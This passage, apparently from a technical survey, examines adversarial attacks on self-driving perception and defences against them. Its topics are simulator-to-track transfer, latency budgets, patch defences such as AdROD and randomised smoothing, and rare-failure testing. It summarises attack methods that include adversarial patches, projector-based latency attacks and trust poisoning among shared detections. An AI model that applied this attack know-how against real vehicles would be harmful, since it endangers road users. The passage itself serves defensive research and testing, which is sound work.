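Models trained on Fang and colleagues' simulated scans did much better on the team's own recordings than on KITTI. On those recordings, a model that marks the points belonging to each object scored 91.0 after training on 100,000 simulated scans and 93.3 after training on 16,000 real ones. Adding 1,600 real scans to the simulated ones raised the score to 94.1. The researchers attribute the poor KITTI result to differences between the training and test environments, and recommend scanning streets like those where the car will drive. A Level 5 developer cannot scan every kind of street, so the KITTI result is more relevant to Level 5 driving.

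The position of the simulated vehicles strongly affected the model's score, as the second theorem suggests. In a separate comparison, the model scored 66.0 when the researchers placed objects randomly on the road and 83.4 when they copied real positions.

A LiDAR simulator also has to account for missing echoes. A real sensor returns about 10% fewer points than a simple calculation predicts, because some echoes are too weak to register. LiDARsim uses a neural network to predict which ones disappear. On the researchers' own data, this raised the average precision of a detector trained on simulated data from 69.2 to 71.6, compared with 75.2 for one trained on real data. Replacing the scanned vehicles with 140 computer models lowered precision to 65.9, so realistic vehicle shapes mattered more than the missing echoes.

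A weak LiDAR echo can leave a car too little distance to stop. According to *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a typical automotive LiDAR can detect an object at 120 metres if it reflects 80% of the light, but at no more than about 50 metres if it reflects only 10%. At 100 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example needs 72.6 metres to stop on a dry road. A simulator that ignores reflectivity would show the car a dark van in time to stop, but the real LiDAR would detect the van too late.

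Newer simulators learn much of the sensor's behaviour from recordings. Some reconstruct a recorded street in 3D and render it from new viewpoints. Generative simulators produce new images or point clouds that resemble the recordings. Haghighi and colleagues explain that many of these methods learn to match the overall distribution of real data, without a real measurement of each simulated scene for comparison. A generated image can therefore look realistic but differ from what the camera would have recorded in that scene.

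A generative model trained on ordinary recordings may smooth away the details that make an adversarial pattern work, because those recordings contain few if any such patterns. This is a serious problem for tests of these patterns. A scene reconstructed from a recording keeps the original light and shadows, so if a tester adds a patterned van, the simulator still has to calculate how the print would look in that light. Better scores on ordinary vehicles do not show that a simulator reproduces the pattern's details or its lighting correctly.

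### When a simulated verdict holds

A simulator can give an average score close to the real one and still give the wrong result for many individual vehicles. Manivasagam and colleagues took a detector trained on real data and tested it on real scans and on simulated copies of the same scenes. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, its average precision was 75.2 on the real scans and 77.9 on the simulated ones. Whether it found or missed a vehicle was the same in both tests in 86.5% of cases at that threshold, and in 94.7% at a threshold of 0.5.

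Simulation and road tests can agree on most vehicles even when the simulator fails to predict most real misses. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 vehicles on the road and 100 of the same 1,000 in simulation, with only 33 missed in both. The tests disagree on 67 + 67 = 134 vehicles, so they agree on 86.6%, but the simulator predicted only 33 of the 100 real misses. Developers should therefore report the share of real misses that the simulator predicts alongside overall agreement.

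The comparison also has to include the whole car, because the simulated stop-sign tests showed that a high rate of missed detections may not change how the car drives. For this reason, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

### Searching real recordings for a simulated failure

Rebuilding every simulated failure on a test track takes a lot of work. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching labelled recordings for real scenes that match the simulated one. The developer can then run the detector on those scenes to see whether it fails there too.

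The developer first describes the scene in Scenic, a programming language in which positions and other properties can vary within set ranges. One example program describes a car 4 to 10 metres ahead that is not at an intersection. Suppose a labelled frame shows the automated car on the road and another car 7 metres directly ahead. The algorithm checks whether the program could have produced each position and direction in turn, then whether the other car is outside the intersection. If every check succeeds, the frame matches. If the other car were 12 metres ahead, the distance check would fail and the algorithm would reject the frame.

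A frame may contain several cars, which the algorithm must match to the cars in the program. It tries the possible assignments, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects. If somebody specifies the assignment beforehand, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of objects.

The researchers tested the algorithm on five scenarios, using 700 nuScenes images with at most four objects each, and compared its results with those of three people. The algorithm found every image that all three people had selected. For pedestrians at an intersection, it found 58 images, while the people agreed on 42. The people had overlooked eight of the 16 extra images, and inaccurate labels caused the other eight to be matched wrongly. Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes, while a person needed about an hour for all five scenarios. The algorithm was more thorough than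 the people but not faster, though it can run unattended.

Kim and colleagues tested the search but did not run a detector on the results. Their method handles only single moments, so it cannot search for a van that stays hidden for three seconds. Rare scenes may produce too few matches to show whether a detector is reliable. The search for two vehicles crossing an intersection found seven images. A detector that fails in 30% of such scenes would still get all seven right about 8% of the time.

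A more basic problem for attacks is that the method ignores any property the labels do not record. The nuScenes labels in this experiment contained only position, direction and object type, so a search for a patterned van would return ordinary vans. If the detector found them all, the developer might wrongly conclude that the simulated failure was not real. Testers therefore have to stage the attack itself, but the search is still useful as a control, because a detector that misses ordinary vans in the same position has a problem that does not depend on the pattern.

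### A loop between simulator and vehicle

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MetAdv, a test platform that connects a simulator to physical vehicles. Its top layer lets the tester choose an attack and a driving system. The middle layer runs the scene in CARLA and controls the traffic, weather and simulated sensors. The bottom layer passes control commands to a real vehicle in a physical copy of the scene. A developer can start with software alone, then add the car's hardware, and finally use a complete vehicle.

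The platform also creates dangerous traffic. A language model picks a road user whose behaviour could threaten the automated car, and the platform adds other vehicles on risky paths to make a collision more likely. The tester can combine this scene with any of 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. For camouflage, one renderer calculates the pattern on the vehicle and CARLA's renderer produces the background.

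MetAdv supports Apollo and openpilot, two small laboratory vehicles, and production cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. The three-page description doesn't report how often results from the simulator and the vehicles agree, so it shows how testers could measure transfer but not that transfer occurs. Some of its measurements, such as how often the driver takes over, depend on a human driver. A Level 5 test would instead have to record collisions, unnecessary braking and missed frames.

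If a vehicle only carries out the simulator's commands, the test covers its brakes and steering but not its detection. Testing detection requires the car's own cameras and LiDAR to record the physical attack and its software to determine when to brake.

### A test of transfer

A convincing test would compare how the car approaches a van in simulation and on a closed track, with the same speed, distance, light and road surface. On the track, testers would use a soft replica of a van that the car can hit safely. They would repeat each approach with the van in normal paint, a random pattern and an adversarial pattern, with and without the defence. Separate runs would add false vehicles to an empty road. Testers would set the detector, the conditions and the pass limits before the first run and keep them unchanged throughout.

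For each approach to the van, testers would record the longest run of missed frames and compare it with the limit calculated from the braking distance. For phantoms, they would record how long the car braked. The results would then answer three separate questions:

| What should transfer | Comparison | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Adversarial and random patterns on the track | The adversarial pattern causes no more misses than the random one |
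| Defence | Track runs with and without the defence | The defence does not reduce the errors, or they still exceed the limit |
| Verdict | Each simulated approach and its match on the track | The car passes in simulation and fails on the track |

If an attack does not transfer, testers should redesign it with recordings from the car's own sensors before they call the detector robust.

Testers should count false passes, where a car passes in simulation but fails on the track, separately from false failures, because a false pass could lead to someone's death, while a false failure wastes the developer's time. If 60 independent approaches pass in simulation and all of them pass on the track, the false-pass rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of scene and attack tested. After a single false pass, the developer should stop using the simulator as evidence for that kind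 of scene until somebody has found and corrected the cause and repeated the test with new approaches.

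## Real-time inference

A defence that works on a test track also has to run fast enough on the car's own computer, because the car keeps moving towards whatever is ahead while the defence runs.

### From exposure to braking

The earlier braking example allowed 0.3 seconds before the brakes act. If the clock starts when the sensor records the van, that time might divide like this:

| Stage | Time |
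|---|---|
| Camera exposure and data transfer | 30 ms |
| Detection | 50 ms |
| Tracking and fusion | 20 ms |
| Planning | 50 ms |
| Brakes reach full force | 150 ms |
| Total | 300 ms |

The sensor's frame rate can add further delay. At 10 frames per second, a new scan arrives every 100 ms. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, so if a van comes into view just after one scan, the car will be that much closer before the next scan records it.

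Each extra 100 ms of computing also adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance at 100 km/h, so the detector can miss one fewer frame. On a dry road at that speed, with the van visible from 100 metres, it could miss 9. A defence that added a full second would raise the stopping distance from 72.6 to 100.4 metres, so the car would hit the van even if the detector never missed it.

### Average latency, worst-case latency and throughput

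Latency is the time between a frame's arrival and its result, while throughput is the number of frames the system finishes per second. A pipeline with three 50 ms stages can work on three frames at once and finish 20 per second, but each result arrives 150 ms after its frame.

A good average can hide a dangerous delay. If 99 frames take 50 ms each and the hundredth takes one second, the average is about 60 ms, well within a deadline of 100 ms. During the slow frame, a car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres without new information. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, recommend measuring how late each result is:

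tardiness = max(0, completion time − deadline)

The slow frame has a tardiness of 900 ms and the others have none. Gu and colleagues also recommend reporting the longest run of missed deadlines. That figure can be compared with the limit on missed frames, because a result that arrives too late is as useless to the planner as a missed detection.

Safety depends on the worst-case delay because the car has to stop in time even on slow frames, which an attacker may be able to cause deliberately. The slowest frame in a test may not be the slowest possible, so developers also need a limit built into the software, such as a maximum number of boxes. The SAE levels do not set a deadline for perception. Gu and colleagues point out that the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and the design of the system.

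In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of a small YOLO detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. The detector processed 66.9 images per second at 640 × 640 pixels, or one every 15 ms. At that rate, a car with six cameras would need 90 ms to process one image from each in turn, which leaves less time for a defence.

### Cleaning the image

The simplest defences alter every image before detection to try to destroy any adversarial pattern. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels. Randomisation resizes the image, pads its edges or adds noise. Diffusion-based purification uses a generative model trained to remove noise from images. It alternates between removing noise and pulling the result back towards the original image to preserve the scene.

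*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two models, the one openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead and a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector. The distance tests used recorded videos with digital patches added to the car ahead. The table shows the average distance error in metres under Auto-PGD, the attack that caused the largest errors. A positive error means the model overestimated the distance.

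| Defence | Added time per frame | Car at 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +34.5 | +8.4 | +8.1 | +8.5 |
| Median blurring | About 20 ms | +25.6 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Bit-depth reduction | About 20 ms | +28.9 | +7.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Randomisation | About 20 ms | +5.0 | −0.2 | −11.6 | −21.3 |
| Diffusion | 1–2 s | +5.0 | −1.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | None | +5.8 | +2.9 | +3.4 | +1.5 |

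Blurring and bit-depth reduction helped least within 20 metres, where an error is most dangerous. Randomisation worked well there but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres too close, which could cause unnecessary braking. Diffusion produced no such extreme error, but it needs one to two seconds per frame, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres. The distance errors are averages in which positive and negative values can cancel out, so the typical error may be larger.

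Adversarial training adds no processing time in the vehicle. Chen and colleagues warn that it reduced accuracy at long range, because the retrained model placed distant cars 43 metres too close when the images contained random noise. Under the three deliberate attacks, however, its average error at that range was below 1.5 metres. The 43-metre figure is so much larger that it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

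The fast methods did not help against the stop-sign attack RP2. YOLOv8 detected 83.8% of the attacked signs without a defence, 83.6% with blurring and 81.3% with randomisation. Diffusion raised the figure to 90.0%.

### Finding and masking a patch

Some defences are meant to alter only the patch. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) weakens areas where the brightness changes sharply. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a neural network to mark suspicious pixels, then estimates the patch's full shape and masks it. Jedi detects areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how irregular the pixels are.

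Wu and colleagues compared their own system, AdROD, with several other defences. They added patches digitally to photographs and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, misclassified it or misplaced its bounding box. Times are relative to the undefended detector's.

| Defence | Time per image | mAP, no attack | Success on stop signs (RP2) | Success on people (square patch) | Success on cars (fixed patch) |
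|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 56.2% | 70% | 59% | 91% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 53.7% | 68% | 57% | 90% |
| LGS | 1.1 | 47.2% | 49% | 30% | 65% |
| SAC | 5.6 | 55.8% | 70% | 12% | 64% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 55.7% | 60% | 34% | 91% |
| AdROD, continuous mode | 13.1 | 54.1% | 18% | 9% | 25% |

LGS is fast, but it lowered mAP by nine percentage points on ordinary images. SAC protected the detection of people well against square patches but did not protect the detection of stop signs, probably because it is designed to find square patches with fine, noisy textures. LGS and Jedi, which look for irregular pixels, made a smoother patch more effective. It succeeded on 38% of stop signs without a defence, 41% with LGS and 48% with Jedi.

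The attackers in this comparison designed their patches against the undefended detector. Patches designed against both the detector and the defence would probably be more effective. Masking can also remove real objects, as when PAD misclassified people as patches.

### The cost of a certificate

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. In randomised smoothing, the software adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image. It runs the detector on every copy and takes the median of the results, such as the median confidence score for a van.

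Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and an attacker changes the image by d. The size of the change, ‖d‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If ‖d‖ is at most ε, the median score after the attack must lie between two percentiles of the scores before it:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the van's score at the 16th percentile is above the detection threshold, no change of that size can push the median below it. A full detector also needs a rule for matching boxes across the copies.

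The software can only estimate the percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence and requires many copies. Processing 1,000 copies in sequence at 40 ms each would take 40 seconds per frame, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 1.1 kilometres. Finishing within 100 ms would require 400 processors working in parallel.

Using fewer copies weakens the certificate. If the van scores above the threshold in all 1,000 copies, the largest change a developer can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 2.5σ. With ten copies, the largest certifiable change is practically zero.

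Even the larger limit is too small for a printed patch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the limit is about 0.62. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels with three colours has 7,500 values. Changing each by 0.5 gives a ‖d‖ of 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is about 70 times the limit. Certifying such a patch would require noise with a standard deviation about 18 times the full brightness range, which would make any vehicle in the image unrecognisable.

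ObjectSeeker provides a certified guarantee against patches. It masks different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version. If one mask covers the whole patch but leaves enough of the vehicle visible, the patch cannot affect the detection in that version. The guarantee holds for any patch pattern, but only if the patch fits under a mask and the detector can recognise what remains of the vehicle. In Wu and colleagues' test, ObjectSeeker gave no protection against the fixed patch on cars and multiplied running time by 96.6, which corresponds to about 1.4 seconds per image on the Xavier.

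Better scheduling can reduce the delay. *ARES* (2025) describes a scheduler for certified patch defences that increased the frame rate by up to 8.9 times. The paper includes a schedulability analysis, which checks in advance whether all tasks will meet their deadlines. The same speed-up would still leave ObjectSeeker at about 150 ms per frame on the Xavier, too slow for 10 frames per second.

### AdROD

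An attacker usually designs a patch for one fixed set of weights. AdROD generates new detectors for each frame from random numbers that the attacker cannot know in advance. For a layer with weight matrix Θ, small networks turn the random numbers into two narrow matrices, B and A, and the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA

If Θ is a 512 × 512 matrix, it contains 262,144 values, while B and A together contain only 4,096 at the width of 4 that Wu and colleagues chose. Using B and A in place of Θ reduced the networks that generate the weights from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. AdROD also shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, in a different order for each detector. Training teaches each generated detector to work with its own shuffled version. It uses only ordinary images, so it does not depend on a particular attack.

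A patch succeeded on 73% of stop signs against the ordinary detector. Varying the weights reduced this to 61%, shuffling the pixels reduced it to 50%, and doing both reduced it to 20%. In these tests, the system accepted a box from any of its ten detectors. This rule also let in many false boxes, and mAP on ordinary images fell from 56.2% to 42.4%.

AdROD's continuous mode recovers most of that accuracy by using disagreement between the detectors. A patch tends to fool only some of them, so their scores for the attacked object vary widely, while they tend to agree on ordinary false boxes. The system keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus the ten low-confidence boxes on which the detectors disagree most. It then merges these with the ordinary detector's boxes, which brings mAP back to 54.1%.

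This mode runs at 5.4 frames per second on the Xavier, or about 185 ms per frame, so it misses a 100 ms deadline on every frame. The low frame rate also delays the tracker. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, the last three take another 0.56 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 15 metres.

The on-demand mode normally runs only the ordinary detector and a tracker, which takes 3% longer than the detector alone. When a tracked object disappears abruptly, without shrinking or leaving the view, the tracker predicts its position for three frames. If the object is still missing, AdROD generates detectors one at a time until one finds it. Under attack, this took an average of 5.08 times as long as ordinary detection, or about 72 ms per frame.

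Wu and colleagues say that the average detection time meets a 100 ms deadline, but the worst case does not. Running k generated detectors takes 1.21k + 1.03 times as long as ordinary detection. All ten take 13.13 times as long, or about 186 ms, and only four can run within the deadline. A developer could stop at four, but would then have to measure the protection again.

In an outdoor test, a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch from 20 metres away. The ordinary detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames with AdROD's continuous mode and 5.8% with its on-demand mode. AdROD was less effective in a third-party test with a different camera and a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. Two patches succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames without a defence, 31% and 22% with the continuous mode, and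 about 34% each with the on-demand mode.

The evidence for vehicles is thinner, consisting of 218 images of cars with digital patches. On these images, the continuous mode reduced one attack's success rate from 91% to 25% and another's from 87% to 29%. In a separate stop-sign test, attackers who knew how AdROD generates its detectors raised their success rate only from 20% to 26%. When they designed a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, it was weak even against the ordinary detector, so a better search might find a more effective patch.

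Wu and colleagues also simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, with 20 perception updates per second. Neither mode missed a stop at up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand mode occasionally missed one, and it missed more at 5 to 10 updates per second. The continuous mode missed none, even at these lower rates. The simulation did not include motorway speeds.

AdROD does not address false vehicles. Its on-demand mode also needs to track an object before it can respond to the object's disappearance, so a van camouflaged from first sight would not trigger it. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback. *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a related defence that generates varied detectors for point clouds.

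### Checks over time and across cameras

Real vehicles do not vanish between frames, so a sudden change in the detector's output can reveal an attack. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) uses earlier frames to detect patches that make objects disappear and tests the method on driving videos. Like AdROD's on-demand mode, such a check needs at least one earlier frame in which the detector found the object.

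Other checks test for delayed sensor data. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* presents AION, which learns how camera and LiDAR features normally change together and measures how far the two streams have drifted apart. When one sensor was under attack, AION scored a random attacked example higher than a random normal one about 95% of the time. A high score is useful evidence of a problem, but a car that braked on every high score could brake very often.

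Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, designed an attack detector for end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Such systems may not output boxes that a defence could compare. AD2 takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views and compresses each image into 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the cameras and another compares the two moments. AD2 then classifies the input as normal or as one of three attacks:

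- **Blur:** Sound waves disturb the sensors that stabilise the camera.
- **Coloured stripes:** Electromagnetic interference corrupts the image data.
- **False objects:** Small digital changes make a detector report objects that are not there.

The check takes 0.16 ms on a Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation graphics card. Even on a vehicle computer 20 times slower, the check would take only about 3 ms.

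AD2 classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, but the training data came from the same simulator and contained the same three attacks. The attackers did not know about the defence. AD2 raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal examples, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. AD2 may also miss a printed pattern on a van, because the pattern is physically present and looks consistent across cameras and frames.

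Sahu and colleagues also measured how the attacks affect driving, using a score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every frame reduced the driving model Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1, and blurring every eleventh frame reduced it to 36. All scores come from one simulated route of 1.1 kilometres. Another model, Interfuser, scored higher under some attacks than without one, so small differences between scores mean little.

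### Attacks that cause delay

An attacker can also try to delay the detector's output. Non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes overlapping candidate boxes, compares up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n boxes, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. A pattern that produces thousands of false boxes can therefore greatly increase the computation.

The delay often grows much less than the number of pairs because graphics processors compare many pairs at once. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that increased the candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the possible pairs about 35,000-fold, but the time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. They also discuss EVADE, an independent study in which four NMS attacks on 15 YOLO models did not transfer between YOLO versions. EVADE's calculations suggest that the attacks cannot exceed a budget of 100 to 500 ms when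 NMS runs on a graphics processor.

Trackers are more vulnerable because they compare new boxes with the objects they already follow and keep false objects for several frames. *SlowTrack* (2023) presents a joint attack on detection and tracking that led to crashes in 95% of simulated runs, but leaves open whether the attack works in the physical world. Gu and colleagues report that, on a Jetson AGX Orin, the attack increased the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 ms.

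*SlowPerception* (2024) reports a physical version of the latency attack that uses a projector costing about $500. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. The tracker caused 99% of that delay. Delays ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds across the systems and scenes tested.

SlowLiDAR applies the same idea to point clouds. Detectors sort points into a grid, which makes it hard to calculate which changes would slow them most, so SlowLiDAR uses a smooth approximation of that step. The paper reports that the attack slowed six LiDAR detection pipelines, but the experiments were digital and do not show that a laser or a physical object could cause the same delay.

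### Caps on boxes and tracked objects

A cap on the number of boxes limits the delay only if it applies before the slow step. By default, the widely used Ultralytics software for YOLO keeps at most 300 boxes after NMS. This limits how many boxes reach the tracker in each frame but does not reduce the work of NMS, which needs a separate cap on the boxes that enter it. EVADE found that YOLOv5 sends at most 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000.

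The tracker needs its own cap because false objects accumulate across frames. If each frame adds 300 and the tracker keeps them for 6 frames, it could hold 1,800, or 12,000 if it keeps them for 40 frames. The SlowTrack attack remained effective in a test that limited the detector to 500 boxes per frame.

Attacks can also slow systems whose detectors do not use non-maximum suppression (NMS). Gu and colleagues describe TrackFlood, an attack on such detectors that left their running time almost unchanged but slowed the tracker. With small changes to the image, total time rose by at most 47% with one tracker, and no frame missed a 33 ms deadline. With changes four times as large, total time rose up to 13.5-fold with another tracker, and every frame missed the deadline.

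A cap on the number of boxes can also cause a delay attack to make the software miss a vehicle. If the software keeps the 300 highest-scoring boxes and an attacker creates 300 false ones that score higher than a real van, the software discards the van's box. Developers could reduce this risk by reserving places for boxes in the car's path and for vehicles the tracker has already confirmed. They can also train the detector to resist delay attacks, as Wang, Wang and colleagues do in *Can't Slow Me Down*.

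On-demand defences give attackers another way to cause delay. An attacker who repeatedly makes tracked objects disappear could keep triggering AdROD's extra detectors, and a frame that needs all ten takes about 186 ms. Developers should therefore include the defence when they test for delay attacks.

### What the car should do after an alarm

A Level 5 car cannot hand control to a driver when a defence raises an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave this to future work. If AdROD's on-demand mode cannot recover a lost object for some time, it issues a warning and switches off its extra detectors to save computing power. Because there is no driver to act on the warning, the planner should keep treating the lost object as a possible obstacle.

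The following responses are a proposal based on the braking limits, not a tested procedure:

| Alarm | First response | If the alarm continues |
|---|---|---|
| A tracked van disappears abruptly | Keep the van in the plan at its predicted position and slow down gently | Brake early enough to stop before that position, unless another sensor shows that it is clear |
| The camera images appear manipulated | Keep the vehicles that the camera detects, but rely on other sensors to show that the road is clear | Drive slowly to a safe place and stop |
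| The camera and LiDAR data are out of step | Stop merging the data and accept vehicles from either sensor | Drive slowly to a safe place and stop |
| The detector misses its deadline | Count the frame as missed and plan with the last confirmed objects | Brake using a separate controller that does not depend on the delayed software |

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h when an alarm indicates that its cameras can't be relied on to show whether the road is clear, and its LiDAR can detect a dark van only from 50 metres. On a dry road, the car can stop within 50 metres if it is travelling at about 82 km/h or less. Braking gently at 2 m/s² slows it to that speed in 2.5 seconds and shortens the gap to a following driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds by about 7.5 metres. Harder braking would reduce the time the car is in danger of hitting an undetected van, but increase the risk of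 a rear-end collision.

Too much caution can also keep a vehicle from finishing its route in time. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses under attack. Without any attack, however, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

Attackers can also trigger alarms on purpose. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied vehicles that share detections and stop trusting any vehicle that disagrees with the rest. The researchers designed objects that one vehicle misses but others detect from different directions. The defences then flagged or suppressed the honest vehicle's data in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Excluding disputed areas from the trust calculation reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%.

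An alarm could make a car mistakenly discard a sensor that is working correctly. After any alarm, the car should report the alarm's location to its operator, because a pattern that stops one car could stop every car of the same model that passes it.

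## Efficient evaluation in simulation

A developer also has to show how rarely the detector and its defences fail. Most of that evidence has to come from a simulator, since nobody can stage millions of near-collisions on a test track. Even in a simulator, running the full detector on every frame is too slow to find rare failures by chance.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose a car fails a random test with probability p. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

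(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A bound of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and one in a million needs about three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million tests to reach one in a million. Any change to the detector restarts the count, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

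Showing that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 3,400 years for one car driving day and night.

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even more tests. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the relative error of an estimate from N random runs as about 1/√(Nμ), where μ is the true failure probability. If μ is one in a million, a relative error of 1% requires 10 billion runs.

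### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so:

estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ 1[run i crashes] × p(run i) / q(run i)

N is the number of runs, and 1[run i crashes] is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Run i has probability p with the real detector and q in the altered simulation.

For example, suppose a car crashes if its detector misses a van in four frames in a row, and it misses each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The crash probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the tester raises the miss probability to 0.5, the car crashes in one run in 16, and the tester corrects for the change by weighting each crash by (0.1/0.5)⁴ = 0.0016. In 1,600 runs, the tester can expect 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0016 / 1,600 = 0.0001, the true probability. The typical error is about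 10%. Without raising the miss probability, the tester would need about a million runs for the same precision.

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied the method to emergency braking in CARLA. The car starts at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another car that later brakes abruptly. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. A small network trained on real KITTI images predicts whether the camera detector YOLOv3 would detect the car ahead.

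| How the simulation chose misses | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the predicted rate | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% everywhere | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% everywhere | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| At learned rates | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Learning the rates took ten rounds of 100 extra simulations. After each round, the method made misses more likely in situations like those in the runs that came closest to a crash. It eventually lowered the detection rate only at distances where a miss could cause a crash. The flat 50% rate caused more crashes, but those runs included so many misses that weren't needed to cause the crash that the real detector would almost never produce such runs. A few runs with relatively large weights therefore dominated the estimate.

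Nobody can check the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ directly, because that would take far too many random runs. The network was also a weak predictor, scoring a detected vehicle higher than a missed one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It treats successive misses as independent given the vehicle's position, type and occlusion, so if glare causes a long run of misses, the true crash probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

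### Searching for the worst case

Importance sampling estimates an average over ordinary driving, but an attacker chooses the scene. If p(s) is how often scene s occurs and F(s) is the probability that the car fails in it, the two quantities are:

average failure rate = Σ p(s) × F(s)

worst-case failure rate = max over s in A of F(s)

A is the set of scenes that the attacker can create. A rare scene in which the car always fails hardly changes the average failure rate, but it raises the worst-case rate to 100% if an attacker can create it.

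Importance sampling cannot correct this, because its weights keep the estimate equal to the real-world average. Suppose a tester puts a patterned van in half of all runs, although only one van in a billion carries the pattern. Each crash caused by the pattern then has a weight of 10⁻⁹/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the attack has almost no effect on the estimate.

Search-based testing changes the scene from run to run to reduce a safety margin, such as the smallest gap between the car and the van, without using the weights. Suppose an attack has two settings with 1,000 possible values each, and only one of the million combinations causes a crash. Random testing would need about a million runs to find it. If the gap shrinks steadily as each setting approaches its worst value, and the settings do not affect each other, a search that keeps narrowing the range needs about 15 runs per setting. If the gap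 does not show how close the settings are to causing a crash, the search does no better than random testing.

The margin should measure danger, because many detection errors hardly matter. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculated the speed a car would lose to a persistent phantom object and the braking or steering it would need to avoid a missed object. In the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their danger thresholds. These shares depend on the chosen thresholds. They recommend using the metrics to select failures to examine, not to replace closed-loop tests.

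A search can also generate the images themselves. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes steering a generative model towards images that cause detection errors. In one example, a detector labelled a car as a truck and reported an aeroplane that was not there. A developer would still have to check that a real camera could record such a scene.

One failure is enough to show a weakness. But if a search finds none, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the search did not choose its runs at random. The result shows only that this search found no failure in this many runs.

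### A cheap substitute for the detector

Both methods still need many simulations, and the detector takes up much of the computing time. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, replaced it with a surrogate model, in four steps:

1. **Reduce the scene to a few numbers.** For each vehicle, the simulator supplies its position, orientation, speed, rate of turn and size. A coarse simulated LiDAR estimates how much of the vehicle is hidden.
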